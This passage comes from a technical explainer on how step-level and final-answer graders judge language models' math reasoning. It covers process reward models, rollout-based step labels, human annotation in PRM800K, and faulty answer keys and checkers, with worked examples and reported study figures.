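None of these rates separates a slip from an error that destroys the argument. Yeadon and colleagues did separate them, for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for testing AI. The three models gave 154 right answers, of which 24 (16%) contained an error. The team then asked what each error did to the argument:

- 8 were in an exploratory passage, or the model repaired them before its conclusion;
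- 7 were in side claims that the answer didn't need;
- 7 were mistakes in calculation or algebra that left the requested result unchanged;
- 2 left the right answer without a valid argument.

One of the last two questions asked, among other things, whether a resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when a mute adds mass to the bridge. The model correctly answered that it falls, but argued from the resonance's amplitude rather than its frequency. The other question asked how many eigenvalues of an equation lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that the nonzero eigenvalues come in pairs of equal values. The two that affected the count differ, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right.

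On this evidence, about 1% of right answers had no valid argument behind them, even though the questions were hard enough that the models got about a third of them wrong. The 1% figure comes from a small sample and would be higher if the team had counted missing justification. Experts found many of the errors hard to place, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24 solutions.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) report a higher rate for long traces in *Reasoning Jury*. They had the open model nemotron-3-super solve each AIME 2026 problem 64 times, and a panel of other language models graded the reasoning. The panel found at least one minor, major or fatal defect in 505 (33%) of 1,536 traces with right answers. Fatal defects averaged 0.17 per right-answer trace, so at most about 17% of these traces contained one. Wrong-answer traces averaged 2.31 fatal defects.

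The traces averaged about 13,000 tokens, long enough to contain many false starts that a polished solution would omit. Models also assigned the severity labels, which no person checked, and models judge severity unreliably. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes an automated grader that often treated a fatal gap as a missing justification, and gave partial credit to proofs whose whole method had failed.

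### Has the gap narrowed?

The gap between models' performance on final answers and on proofs has narrowed a great deal for the best models on competition problems. In early 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched top human competitors on contests graded by final answer. Yet it scored 25% when experts graded its full proofs from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports that no other model scored as high. Later that year, *MathArena* (2025) found that the leading models beat the top 1% of human participants on the contests it covered but scored below 40% on the proofs of the 2025 IMO.

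GPT-5.4 had the best proof score on the 2026 USAMO, 95%, according to MathArena results reported by Enterprise DNA (2026). Three language models graded these proofs, whereas people graded the 2025 ones, but the change of graders is unlikely to explain the rise from 25% to 95%. The improvement was uneven, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 47%.

These contests measure something slightly different from the trace error rate, because a low proof score can mean that the model never found the answer. They also don't repeat ProcessBench's annotation on new models, so they can't show how much lower than 51.8% the rate would be for those models.

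In more advanced mathematics, models still write plausible proofs with serious gaps. *QEDBENCH* (2026) had experts grade university-level proofs from models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. On analysis problems, average scores were often high (around 0.88 out of 1), but pass rates were lower because many proofs had a sound structure with one or two subtle, fatal gaps. On the research-level problems of *IMProofBench* (2025), logical errors were the most common kind of error, and 42% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses contained one.

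## How do correct-looking steps reach wrong answers?

Steps that look correct can end in an answer marked wrong for four reasons. The solver may reason soundly at first and then make a mistake. The step grader may miss an error. Every step may be valid, but the solution may answer a different question, omit a case or rest on a misreading. Or the answer may be right, but the answer key or checker may be wrong.

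### A sound start and a late slip

ProcessBench includes a solution by Qwen2-7B-Instruct to the problem of finding the whole number n from 0 to 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly states that cosine repeats every 360°, then correctly subtracts 360 from 568 to get cos 208°. The next step uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ). This rule holds for sine, but for cosine the two sides have opposite signs. The false rule turns 208° into −28° and leads to n = 28, but the right answer is 152.

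Neither grader makes a mistake here. The outcome grader rejects the answer, and the step grader passes the first two steps and rejects the third. A conflict appears only if a developer penalises every step for the wrong answer, as with GRPO in the milk problem. The fault then lies in how the developer spread the blame. (Labels from sampled continuations can also penalise a sound step, if the solver tends to slip after it.)

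Short solutions may contain few sound steps to penalise. Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of first errors came within the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, and between the second and sixth steps on the two olympiad-level sets. In longer solutions, the first error can come later.

### How small risks add up

Suppose a trace has 20 steps, each sound with probability 0.98, and the steps are independent. The chance that all of them are sound is:

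0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About a third of traces contain an error, even though only one step in 50 is unsound. In those traces, the first error comes at about step ten on average, so penalizing every step equally also penalizes about nine sound steps that came before the error.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around to ask how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen level s. If each step succeeds with probability p and the solver never repairs a mistake, the length is:

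H = ln s / ln p

If p is the chance that each step is correct, a solution has an even chance of success at about 34 steps when p is 0.98 and about 69 steps when p is 0.99, so halving the risk of error per step roughly doubles the possible length.

Real steps are probably not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, yet accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. The team rewrote the record of earlier turns to find out why. Even with a perfect record, models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, and their accuracy fell further as the team planted more errors. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering were largely free of it.

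These effects change the 67% in opposite directions. If accuracy declines with length, later steps have more than a 2% chance of error, and fewer traces stay sound. But if one error makes the next more likely, errors cluster in the same traces, so at a given average accuracy more traces have none. Differences in problem difficulty have the same effect. If every step is sound on half of the problems, and each step is sound with probability 0.96 on the other half, the average is still 0.98, but 72% of 20-step traces are fully sound.

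### An error that the step grader misses

The false cosine rule looks like a real identity. A step grader that accepts it may well accept the rest of the solution, because the later steps follow from it. The outcome grader correctly rejects the answer. Lightman and colleagues chose such solutions for annotation because their PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each.

Step graders miss many errors. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, Math-Shepherd's PRM located 14.2% of errors and o1-mini located 74.8%. These figures don't show how many flawed solutions passed, because naming the wrong step also counts as a miss.

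Yeadon and colleagues measured these two failures separately. They had eight language models grade their physics traces without seeing the right answer. On the 107 traces that contained an error, the graders identified the faulty step 26% of the time, named a different step 36% of the time, and named no step 38% of the time. The most accurate grader, Claude Fable 5, passed about a quarter of the flawed traces and wrongly flagged about 4% of the sound ones.

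### Valid steps that answer the wrong question

In the milk problem, a solver might correctly work out that the farmer sold 176 gallons and give 176 as the answer. Every line is true, but the answer is wrong because the question asks how much money she earned.

A solver can also drop a case. Suppose a problem asks for the sum of all solutions to |x − 3| = 5. The solver writes x − 3 = 5, gets x = 8 and answers 8. But −2 is also a solution, so the sum is 6. A solver can also misread the problem. For example, the solver might subtract the 18 gallons from yesterday evening's 82 instead of yesterday morning's 68, then calculate correctly from there.

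The outcome grader is right to reject all three solutions. Whether the step grader is wrong to pass them depends on its instructions. A program meant only to recheck the arithmetic can correctly pass every line. Under the ProcessBench definition, which includes conceptual and completeness errors, a grader that passes these solutions is wrong. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) labels misreadings separately from invalid logic. The misreading label covers responses that answer the wrong question, misread a value or misinterpret a constraint.

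A step grader that looks for the first error must choose a step even when the error is a missing case, which doesn't appear on any line. In the absolute-value solution, one annotator might mark x − 3 = 5 for ignoring the other possibility. Another might accept that line as the first of two cases and mark only the conclusion that the sum is 8.

### The solutions that ProcessBench discarded

When experts read carefully, they seem to find an error in nearly every trace that ends in a wrong answer. The exceptions that Zheng and colleagues discarded made up fewer than 1% of solutions, mostly at olympiad level. In physics, once Yeadon and colleagues had corrected the answer keys, all 83 traces with wrong answers contained an error.

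In both studies, however, the annotators could see the reference answer. Zheng and colleagues supplied reference solutions because even expert annotators hesitated without them. An annotator who knows that the final answer is wrong has reason to expect an error in the steps. This makes real errors easier to catch, but it could also lead the annotator to fault a sound step when the reference answer is wrong.

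Yeadon and colleagues tested this effect on seven of their model graders. They took 50 sound traces with right answers and told the graders that a wrong answer was known to be correct. The share of traces the graders flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the grader placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning, not in the conclusion. Human experts may resist this pressure better, and Zheng and colleagues told theirs to check every step.

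The figure of under 1% also leaves out the much larger group of solutions on which annotators couldn't agree. Some of these may have been sound solutions with an answer marked wrong, so the true share could be higher.

### When the answer key is wrong

One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 answered with a general condition, m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), which covers every valid pair. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba et al., 2026) confirms that this answer is complete. The outcome grader, GPT-5 mini, was instructed to treat the key as correct and marked the answer wrong. A step grader that accepts a sound derivation is right to disagree with the outcome grader here.

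Ballon and colleagues found this case while studying two automatic judges, which disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers to 4,181 problems. They examined 100 of the disagreements and traced 11 to wrong or incomplete answer keys and 3 to badly posed problems. If the other disagreements are similar, about 0.9% of the problems have a faulty key. The real share may be higher, because two judges using the same wrong key will often agree.

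Some problems are impossible to answer as written. In the original Omni-MATH, 61 problems had an image in their source contests, but most of those images were missing from the dataset. GPT-5 correctly replied to 28 of these problems that it lacked the information to solve them, and GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong.

Audits of harder collections have found many more faults. Yeadon and colleagues judged the reference answer wrong or unphysical for 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed from Humanity's Last Exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked the whole collection, confirmed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Models' accuracy on questions with a faulty problem statement or reference answer rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the revision.

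Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, which describes the June 2026 update, reports errors in 42% of FrontierMath's research-level problems, which expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. The figure covers any error that led to a correction or removal, so the share of problems with wrong answer keys may be lower. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports four corrected answers from the evaluation of its own problem set, three of which were changed to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given.

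### When the checker rejects a right answer

Even with a correct answer key, a checker may fail to recognise the same answer in another form. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four rule-based checkers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that couldn't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection had to be a mistake.

The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewritten answers (see table). The lowest and third-highest acceptance rates came from two settings of the same library, math-verify, one for plain expressions and the other for LaTeX, the standard code for typesetting mathematics. The highest came from a DeepSeek-Math program that tidies up the text before comparing it.

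| What differs from the key | Checker with a high rejection rate | Checker with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces and punctuation | math-verify, plain: 50.0% | DeepSeek-Math: 4.4% |
| Symbols that mark text as mathematics | math-verify, plain: 48.8% | DeepSeek-Math: 2.1% |
| Square-root notation | DeepSeek-Math: 35.1% | math-verify, LaTeX: 0.2% |
| Fraction or decimal form | DeepSeek-Math: 25.4% | math-verify, plain: 19.1% |

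Math-verify's LaTeX setting also rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets. Differences in spacing and punctuation caused 93% of all its false rejections, partly because about half of the rewrites in its test changed spacing or punctuation. Most of these failures should be easy to fix, since they involve no mathematics.

The fourth checker tries an exact match, then a numerical comparison, then algebra. It accepted 87.3% of the rewritten answers and returned no verdict on the rest, usually because it couldn't parse them. Its numerical comparison allows a difference of one part in 10,000, so it also accepted every wrong answer that was off by one when the true value was 10,000 or more.

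Xin's rates show which forms a checker can't handle, but not how often models write in those forms. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on a reasoning model's actual answers. When the checkers accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected 14% of right answers on average, and 22% on one harder set. Some equivalences depend on context that a general rule lacks. For example, 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, and 3 hours equals 180 minutes.

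In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were right. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the answer key or the response, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

A language model can recognise more equivalent forms, but it makes errors of its own. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, while language models lean towards accepting wrong ones. In one comparison on 500 MATH problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

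Not every model leans towards accepting. Omni-Judge, the model released with Omni-MATH to grade its answers, was the weaker of the two judges that Ballon and colleagues compared. Excluding faulty problems and answer keys, it was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements they examined, mainly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent. In one case, it rejected a fraction that differed from the key only in how far it was simplified. In another, the key was a sum and GPT-5's answer was the closed formula ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A proof is needed to see that these two answers are equal.

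False rejections matter more as solvers improve. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one. If a solver is right half the time, about 9% of the checker's rejections are mistakes. If the solver is right 95% of the time, about 66% are. So when a strong solver's steps all look sound, a "wrong" verdict may be better evidence against the checker than against the reasoning, even though RLVR uses that verdict as the reward.

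## How do automatic labels from sampled continuations handle the conflict?

Checking a final answer takes so little compute that a developer can use it to label steps as well as whole solutions. A model writes several continuations from a given step, a program checks their final answers, and the results become the step's label, so nobody has to read the step. This method also settles any conflict between the step grader and the answer check in advance, because it counts a step as correct if right answers follow from it.

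### How a trace gets its labels

The Math-Shepherd team set out the basic procedure, which later projects have adapted:

1. Cut a trace into steps, usually at line breaks.
2. Give the problem and the first t steps to a model called the completer, which writes N continuations. Each continuation, or rollout, ends in a final answer.
3. Compare each rollout's answer with the answer key.
4. Turn the N results into a label for step t, then do the same for the other steps.

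The label can be hard or soft. If a₁ to a_N are the rollouts' answers and a* is the answer in the key, then:

hard label = 1 if at least one a_j equals a*, and 0 otherwise

soft label = (number of a_j that equal a*) / N

The soft label estimates how likely the completer is to reach the right answer from a given step, while the hard label records only whether it did so at least once in N attempts.

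For the milk solution that fails at step four, the labels might look like this with N = 8. The counts are invented.

| Step | Rollouts that reach $616 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 68 − 18 = 50 gallons | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Correct |
| 2. 68 + 82 = 150 gallons | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Correct |
| 3. 150 + 50 = 200 gallons | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Correct |
| 4. 200 + 24 = 224 gallons sold | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | Correct |
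| 5. 224 × $3.50 = $784 | 0 of 8 | 0 | Wrong |

In one rollout from step four, the completer writes that the farmer can't have sold more milk than she had, and subtracts the 24 gallons after all. That one success gives step four a hard label of "correct", so the hard labels put the first error at step five, one step late. The soft label falls sharply at step four, but a developer who wants a yes-or-no verdict still has to choose the cutoff below which a step counts as wrong.

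For its training set, Math-Shepherd used LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, to write eight rollouts from each step. The set contains about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems. Math-Shepherd used hard labels for convenience, since a language model can learn them with its usual training method by predicting one of two marks, "has potential" or "no potential".

### The final answer decides

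By the last step, a trace has given its answer and the completer has almost nothing to add, so that step's label nearly always matches the outcome grader's verdict on the trace. The labels for earlier steps also come from outcome verdicts, but on the completer's continuations rather than the trace's original continuation.

When a trace reaches the right answer despite a flawed step, that step's value is above zero, because the right answer can follow from it. Its label depends on how often rollouts from the step also reach the right answer. In the second version of the milk problem, step three wrongly totals 210 gallons. Most rollouts from there would correctly subtract 24, get 186 gallons and end at $651, so step three would probably get a low soft label and might get a hard label of "wrong". But step four's mistaken subtraction then gives the true number of gallons sold, 176, so nearly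 every rollout from there would reach the right answer, $616, and step four would pass.

Rollouts can therefore expose errors that usually change the answer, but not errors that leave it unchanged. Even a weak solver almost always reaches the right answer after "x = 3 because 3 is prime", so that step passes. A formula guessed from three small cases also passes if it is right.

Some projects don't sample continuations from solutions that reach the right answer. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) accept every step of such a solution without sampling if the model usually solves the problem. They found few errors in this group and judged that rollouts would take too much compute. They list the remaining errors as a limitation, because sampling relies on the assumption that right answers come from correct steps.

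The opposite conflict, in which every step is sound but the answer is marked wrong, can come from a faulty answer key. Every correct continuation then counts as a failure, and a step gets a good label only if its continuations reach the key's wrong answer. Sampling more continuations does not average out this error. A checker that fails to recognise some right answers does less damage, but it lowers the success count of every step.

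### Searching for the first error

Labelling every step takes a lot of computation. With eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 rollouts, and long traces need many more. Yang and colleagues used about 23,040 hours of A100 GPU time to label nearly a million steps in long, self-correcting solutions.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the computation required with OmegaPRM, an algorithm that uses binary search to find only the first error. It samples rollouts from the midpoint of the solution. If at least one succeeds, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. It keeps halving until one step remains.

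In Luo and colleagues' example, a quarter of the rollouts from step four succeed, so the search moves to a later step. Half of those from step six succeed, so it moves later again. None of those from step seven succeed, so step seven is the first error. With eight rollouts at each point, these three checks take 24 rollouts, compared with 56 for checking the first seven steps in order. In general, for a solution of M steps with k rollouts per check, the number of rollouts grows in proportion to k log M instead of kM.

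The search is valid only if every check is correct, which Luo and colleagues state as an assumption. Every point before the first error must produce at least one successful rollout, and every point from the error onwards must produce none. Suppose an eight-step solution goes wrong at step three. If one rollout from step four repairs the mistake, the search moves to steps five to eight and never returns to the half that contains the error. Now suppose the solution goes wrong at step seven, but all the completer's rollouts from step four fail even though that step is sound. The search then moves to the first half and labels a sound step as the first error. Checking the steps in order is also vulnerable to mistakes, but if a rollout repairs an error, the check at the next step gives another chance to catch it.

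Luo and colleagues tried to limit both mistakes by removing problems that were too easy or too hard for the completer, and they accept that the remaining labels are noisy. They also saved compute by reusing stored rollouts as new solutions to search. With the same compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, while the step-by-step method produced 200,000. This doesn't show that OmegaPRM's labels are more accurate.

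Later researchers disagree about whether the search is worth it. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, examined 22,000 failed solutions and found that first errors tend to come earlier on harder problems, so they start the search nearer the beginning for those problems. Their whole method used 64% less computation than checking the steps in order. Ding and colleagues, however, found OmegaPRM's kind of tree search slow at a large scale, because each check must wait for the previous result and the program must keep track of a large tree. They went back to checking steps in order and stopping at the first one with no successful rollout.

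### Two ways for a label to be wrong

Suppose each rollout from a step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. A single rollout fails with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. So:

P(hard label is "correct") = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In this formula, the soundness of a step affects the label only by changing p, which also depends on the completer and the difficulty of the problem. The label can therefore be wrong in two ways.

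The first is a missed error, in which a flawed step gets the label "correct". If the completer recovers from the flaw 10% of the time, then with N = 8 the chance of a missed error is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%.

The second is a false alarm, in which a sound step gets the label "wrong". If the completer solves a problem only 5% of the time and a sound first step leaves that chance unchanged, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

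Raising N makes false alarms rarer and missed errors more common:

| N | Missed error (p = 0.10) | False alarm (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 95% |
| 4 | 34% | 81% |
| 8 | 57% | 66% |
| 16 | 81% | 44% |
| 32 | 97% | 19% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 4% |

With enough rollouts, any step from which the completer has even a slight chance of success gets a hard label of "correct". Soft labels instead converge to p, the completer's chance of success from that step, as the number of rollouts N grows. More rollouts therefore give a more precise estimate of the step's value, but not of whether the step is sound. The soft label for a sound step on the hard problem converges to 0.05 and the label for the flawed step to 0.10, so the flawed step scores higher.

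Changing N cannot fix that order, because the flawed step has the better chance of success. Within a single problem, though, a sound step usually gives the completer a better chance than a flawed one. Some methods that try to correct the noise therefore compare the success rate after a step with the success rate from the problem alone.

The risk of a false alarm also accumulates over a solution. Suppose a sound solution has ten steps and the completer succeeds 30% of the time from each of them. With eight rollouts per step, the chance of a false alarm is about 6% at any one step, but about 45% for at least one of the ten. If labelling stops at the first "wrong", nearly half of such solutions will have a correct step labelled as an error.

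### Where to draw the line

A developer can also require more than one success, which has the opposite effect to a larger N. Requiring at least two successful rollouts out of eight lowers the chance of missing the flawed step above from 57% to 19%, but raises the chance of a false alarm on the sound step from 66% to 94%.

Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested which threshold works best. Using three million training examples with eight rollouts per step, they trained PRMs with thresholds from one eighth to seven eighths and measured their performance on best-of-8 selection and ProcessBench. Both results got worse as the threshold rose. The most lenient rule, which counts a step as wrong only when all eight rollouts fail, worked best.

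The formula suggests a possible reason. Stricter thresholds mislabel many sound steps on hard problems as errors, and this may do more harm than the flawed steps the lenient rule accepts. But the test compared trained PRMs, so it shows which labels were more useful for training, not which were more accurate. It also used the same threshold for every problem, regardless of difficulty.

A single success is still weak evidence that a step is sound. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 3.17 million step labels for problems with images. Each label came from 16 rollouts under the same lenient rule, and only 3.6% of the steps counted as wrong. Li and colleagues trained one PRM on the quarter of solutions with the lowest success rates, and another on a quarter that favoured solutions with both correct and wrong steps. The second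 PRM did better, although the share of steps labelled wrong was similar in the two quarters (12.6% and 11.0%). They attribute the first PRM's weaker performance to steps in its training data that passed with only a few successes out of 16. They argue that many of these steps are errors that the completer went on to correct.

The two findings are compatible because steps with one or two successes include both flawed steps that the completer sometimes repairs and sound steps on problems it rarely solves. Labeling all of these steps correct lets in some errors, but the Qwen team's test had worse results with a stricter threshold, which labels them all wrong.

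Soft labels avoid the threshold, but the evidence for them is mixed. Luo and colleagues' PRM classified steps more accurately when trained on soft labels (70.1%) than on hard ones (63.3%), while the Math-Shepherd and Qwen teams saw little difference on unfiltered data. Zhang and colleagues argue that a completely correct step should score 1, but a soft label lowers its score whenever the completer makes a mistake later. Soft labels estimated from eight rollouts are also imprecise, typically off by about 0.18 in either direction when the true value is 0.5.

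### How often the labels match human ones

The Math-Shepherd team labelled 160 steps from GSM8K's training problems by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the completer and N = 4, the hard labels matched the human ones on 86% of steps. Two older methods, which compare each step with the steps of a reference solution, matched on 61% to 76%. As the formula predicts, raising N further made the hard labels match less often, which the team attributed to missed errors, but moved the soft labels closer to the human ones.

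The 86% figure is probably favourable. A sample of 160 steps leaves a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, and grade-school problems are the easiest of the commonly used sets. The completer had also trained on an expanded version of the same GSM8K problems. When the team trained a completer without the questions being tested, the labels became markedly worse, and the team concluded that a completer should learn the questions beforehand. The labels in the published training set came from a much smaller completer with N = 8, and the team reported no such accuracy check for MATH problems.

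Xie and colleagues found a much weaker match on harder problems. They compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 completers with part of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' collection of human step labels. The four mathematics models, which had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, matched the human labels 65% to 67% of the time. The three general models matched them 61% to 63% of the time, even though the largest had 32 billion parameters. Random guessing would have matched about half of the time. Neither a more capable completer nor more rollouts eliminated the disagreement.

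Part of the difference from 86% may come from the choice of solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately chose many convincing solutions with wrong answers for annotation, and errors in such solutions are probably harder to locate. Their annotators also marked some steps as wrong for being unreasonable, whereas automatic labels test whether a completer can still reach the answer. Sun and colleagues examined 1,000 steps from the same collection and found this mismatch: some steps that annotators had marked as incorrect still had at least one successful rollout.

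Ding and colleagues tested whether rollouts find the first error in a whole solution. They labelled the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions with four small completers, using eight rollouts per step, and compared the first step with no successful rollout to the error that annotators had marked. By this measure, 56% of the solutions were mislabelled with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer, and 52% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

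These rates look worse than Xie and colleagues' because a label that is one step off counts as a complete failure. When rollouts did detect an error, the location was often roughly right. Human graders also struggle to agree on an exact step. When physicists annotated the same traces for Yeadon and colleagues, pairs named the same first error only 43% of the time and came within one step 64% of the time. Such disagreement can't explain most of the noise on ProcessBench, though, because at least three annotators had to agree on each solution in that dataset.

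Ding and colleagues also found that the labeling mistakes varied with how often the completer could solve the problem from the beginning, which they estimated from 16 attempts. When the completer rarely solved the problem, the labels tended to mark correct steps as wrong and so put the first error too early. When a strong completer usually solved the problem, it tended to repair the first error and fail only after several more, so the labels put the first error too late. Late labels followed this pattern clearly for the stronger Qwen model, but for the Llama model they were spread more evenly across easy and hard problems. Despite the late labels, overall accuracy was highest on problems that the completer could usually solve.

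### Do stronger completers help?

A stronger completer succeeds more often after a sound step, which reduces false alarms, but it also recovers more often from a flawed step, which increases missed errors. The labels improve only if false alarms fall by more than missed errors rise. The following table compares three completers on the same problem, with invented success rates and N = 8.

| Completer | Success after a sound step | Success after a flawed step | False alarm | Missed error |
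|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 1% | 66% | 8% |
| Medium | 60% | 2% | Under 0.1% | 15% |
| Strong | 98% | 60% | Under 0.1% | 99.9% |

Replacing the weak completer with the medium one nearly eliminates false alarms and adds few missed errors. Switching to the strong completer brings no further benefit, because false alarms were already rare, and almost every flawed step is now labeled correct. The best labels come from the completer that is likely to succeed after a sound step and unlikely to succeed after a flawed one, which is not necessarily the one best at mathematics.

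This may explain why studies disagree about completer size. Math-Shepherd found that larger completers gave labels closer to the human ones. Its completers were Llama 2 models from 2023, weak enough that extra ability probably helped mainly with sound steps. Xie and colleagues used models a generation newer and found no steady improvement with size. Specialised training in mathematics mattered more in their comparison, since a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters beat a general one with 32 billion.

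Automatic labels are more likely to miss errors when the completer checks its own work. Sun and colleagues show a case in which the sixth step contains an obvious error, but the completer corrects it in some rollouts and reaches the right answer. Yang and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in long traces, because reasoning models often revisit earlier steps. In the extreme case, the completer discards the flawed step and solves the problem from scratch. Its success rate after any step is then the same as from the problem alone, so the label contains no information about the step.

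Ding and colleagues conclude that the completer's ability should match the difficulty of the problem, which fits Setlur and colleagues' point that very strong and very weak solvers barely distinguish one step from another. Luo and colleagues applied a similar idea by removing problems at both extremes of difficulty. The completer has to be matched to each problem, so no single completer can work equally well for a whole training set.

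All of these measurements used open models from 2023 and 2024. Today's strongest models solve nearly every problem in GSM8K and MATH, so as completers they would probably label most steps there "correct", whether sound or flawed. They could still separate good steps from bad ones on problems they often fail, but on those problems false alarms return and a developer is least likely to have a reliable answer key.

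## How do human step labels handle the conflict?

A human annotator reads the step itself, whereas automatic labelling uses only what follows from it. An annotator can contradict the answer check, for example by rejecting "x = 3 because 3 is prime" even though 3 is right. How often such labels appear in a grader's training data depends on which solutions the annotators receive and whether they can agree about errors that don't make the final answer wrong.

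### Two annotation procedures

Uesato and colleagues gave each annotator a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a solution by their model, and asked for the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. Because their budget was small, they focused on difficult cases, using only problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. Annotators graded three solutions to each problem, and these solutions still included both right and wrong answers.

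Uesato and colleagues required candidate annotators to find the first mistake in at least three of four test solutions, and only 21 of 91 joined the project. A fifth of the problems were labelled by two people each, which exposed four annotators who agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time. The researchers threw out those four annotators' labels, about a fifth of the data, and kept 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. They had also tried asking annotators to rewrite the mistaken step, but gave up partly because people stayed too close to the reference solution, even when the model was following a different and valid approach.

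Lightman and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions that one model built on GPT-4 wrote for MATH problems. Annotators saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings. They didn't see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one route. In the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, annotators stopped at the first step they rated negative. To qualify for this phase, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and they answered further check questions as they worked.

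OpenAI's page for the dataset shows one labelled solution to the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The first two steps only state a plan, and the annotator rated both neutral. The third step wrongly equates 200,000 with 2⁵ × 10⁴, which is 320,000, and the annotator rated it negative. The annotator also rated four alternatives to that step, and the task ended there after less than five minutes. The remaining 13 steps have no rating, although the first ten of them factorise 20! correctly.

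Annotators could accept a final answer only if it was correct and followed clearly from the earlier steps, so an unsupported answer failed even when it matched the answer key. Annotators who thought the problem itself was faulty could report it instead of marking a step wrong.

### Choosing solutions that fool the grader

Lightman and colleagues used disagreement between the graders to choose which solutions people would label. In each of the second phase's ten rounds, the model wrote many solutions to every problem, the current PRM scored them, and a program checked their final answers. Annotators labeled the highest-scoring solutions among those with wrong answers, and the team retrained the PRM on the new labels before the next round.

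These solutions are informative because a solution's score is the product of its step probabilities. If a solution scores 0.80, the PRM gave every step at least 0.80. A wrong answer normally means that at least one of those steps is wrong, so the PRM scored a wrong step highly. Checking the answer reveals this with little effort, and the annotator only has to find the step. Labeling an obvious error that already scores low would improve the PRM much less.

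OpenAI's answer checker sometimes rejects right answers, so the selection included a few sound solutions marked wrong. The PRM also didn't score every selected solution highly. It gave the one about 20! only 0.011.

Collecting the human labels a second time, without this selection, would have cost too much. Lightman and colleagues simulated the comparison instead, with their large PRM in place of the annotators:

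1. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each.
2. They filled 80% of a new training set with the highest-scoring wrong-answer solutions, and 20% with the highest-scoring solutions that remained, whether right or wrong.
3. The large PRM labelled the steps, and a new small PRM learned from the labels.
4. They repeated this with training sets of different sizes and compared the trend with that for randomly chosen solutions.

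"Let's Verify Step by Step" estimates that selecting which solutions to label made the data about 2.6 times as efficient as labeling random ones. The estimate doesn't carry over directly to PRM800K, because the simulation behind it scored all its candidates with one fixed PRM, whereas the real project retrained its PRM between rounds. When the team tried retraining in the simulation, the process became unstable and the final models were no better.

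### What the selection leaves scarce

Only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase reached the correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the small first phase. The second phase's selection targeted solutions that failed the answer check, so it could include one with flawed steps and a right answer only by mistake. The few such solutions in PRM800K must have come from the first phase, from right-answer solutions that researchers added by hand, or from the answer checker's errors.

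How much this matters probably depends on the kind of error. A false calculation looks the same whether or not a later slip cancels it, so a PRM can learn to spot it from solutions with wrong answers. Unsupported guesses are harder to learn from these solutions. A solution that guesses a formula from three small cases can enter the dataset if the formula is wrong, but not if it happens to be right. The PRM is therefore trained on negative labels for guesses mainly when they are false, and may learn to recognise false guesses instead of unsupported ones.

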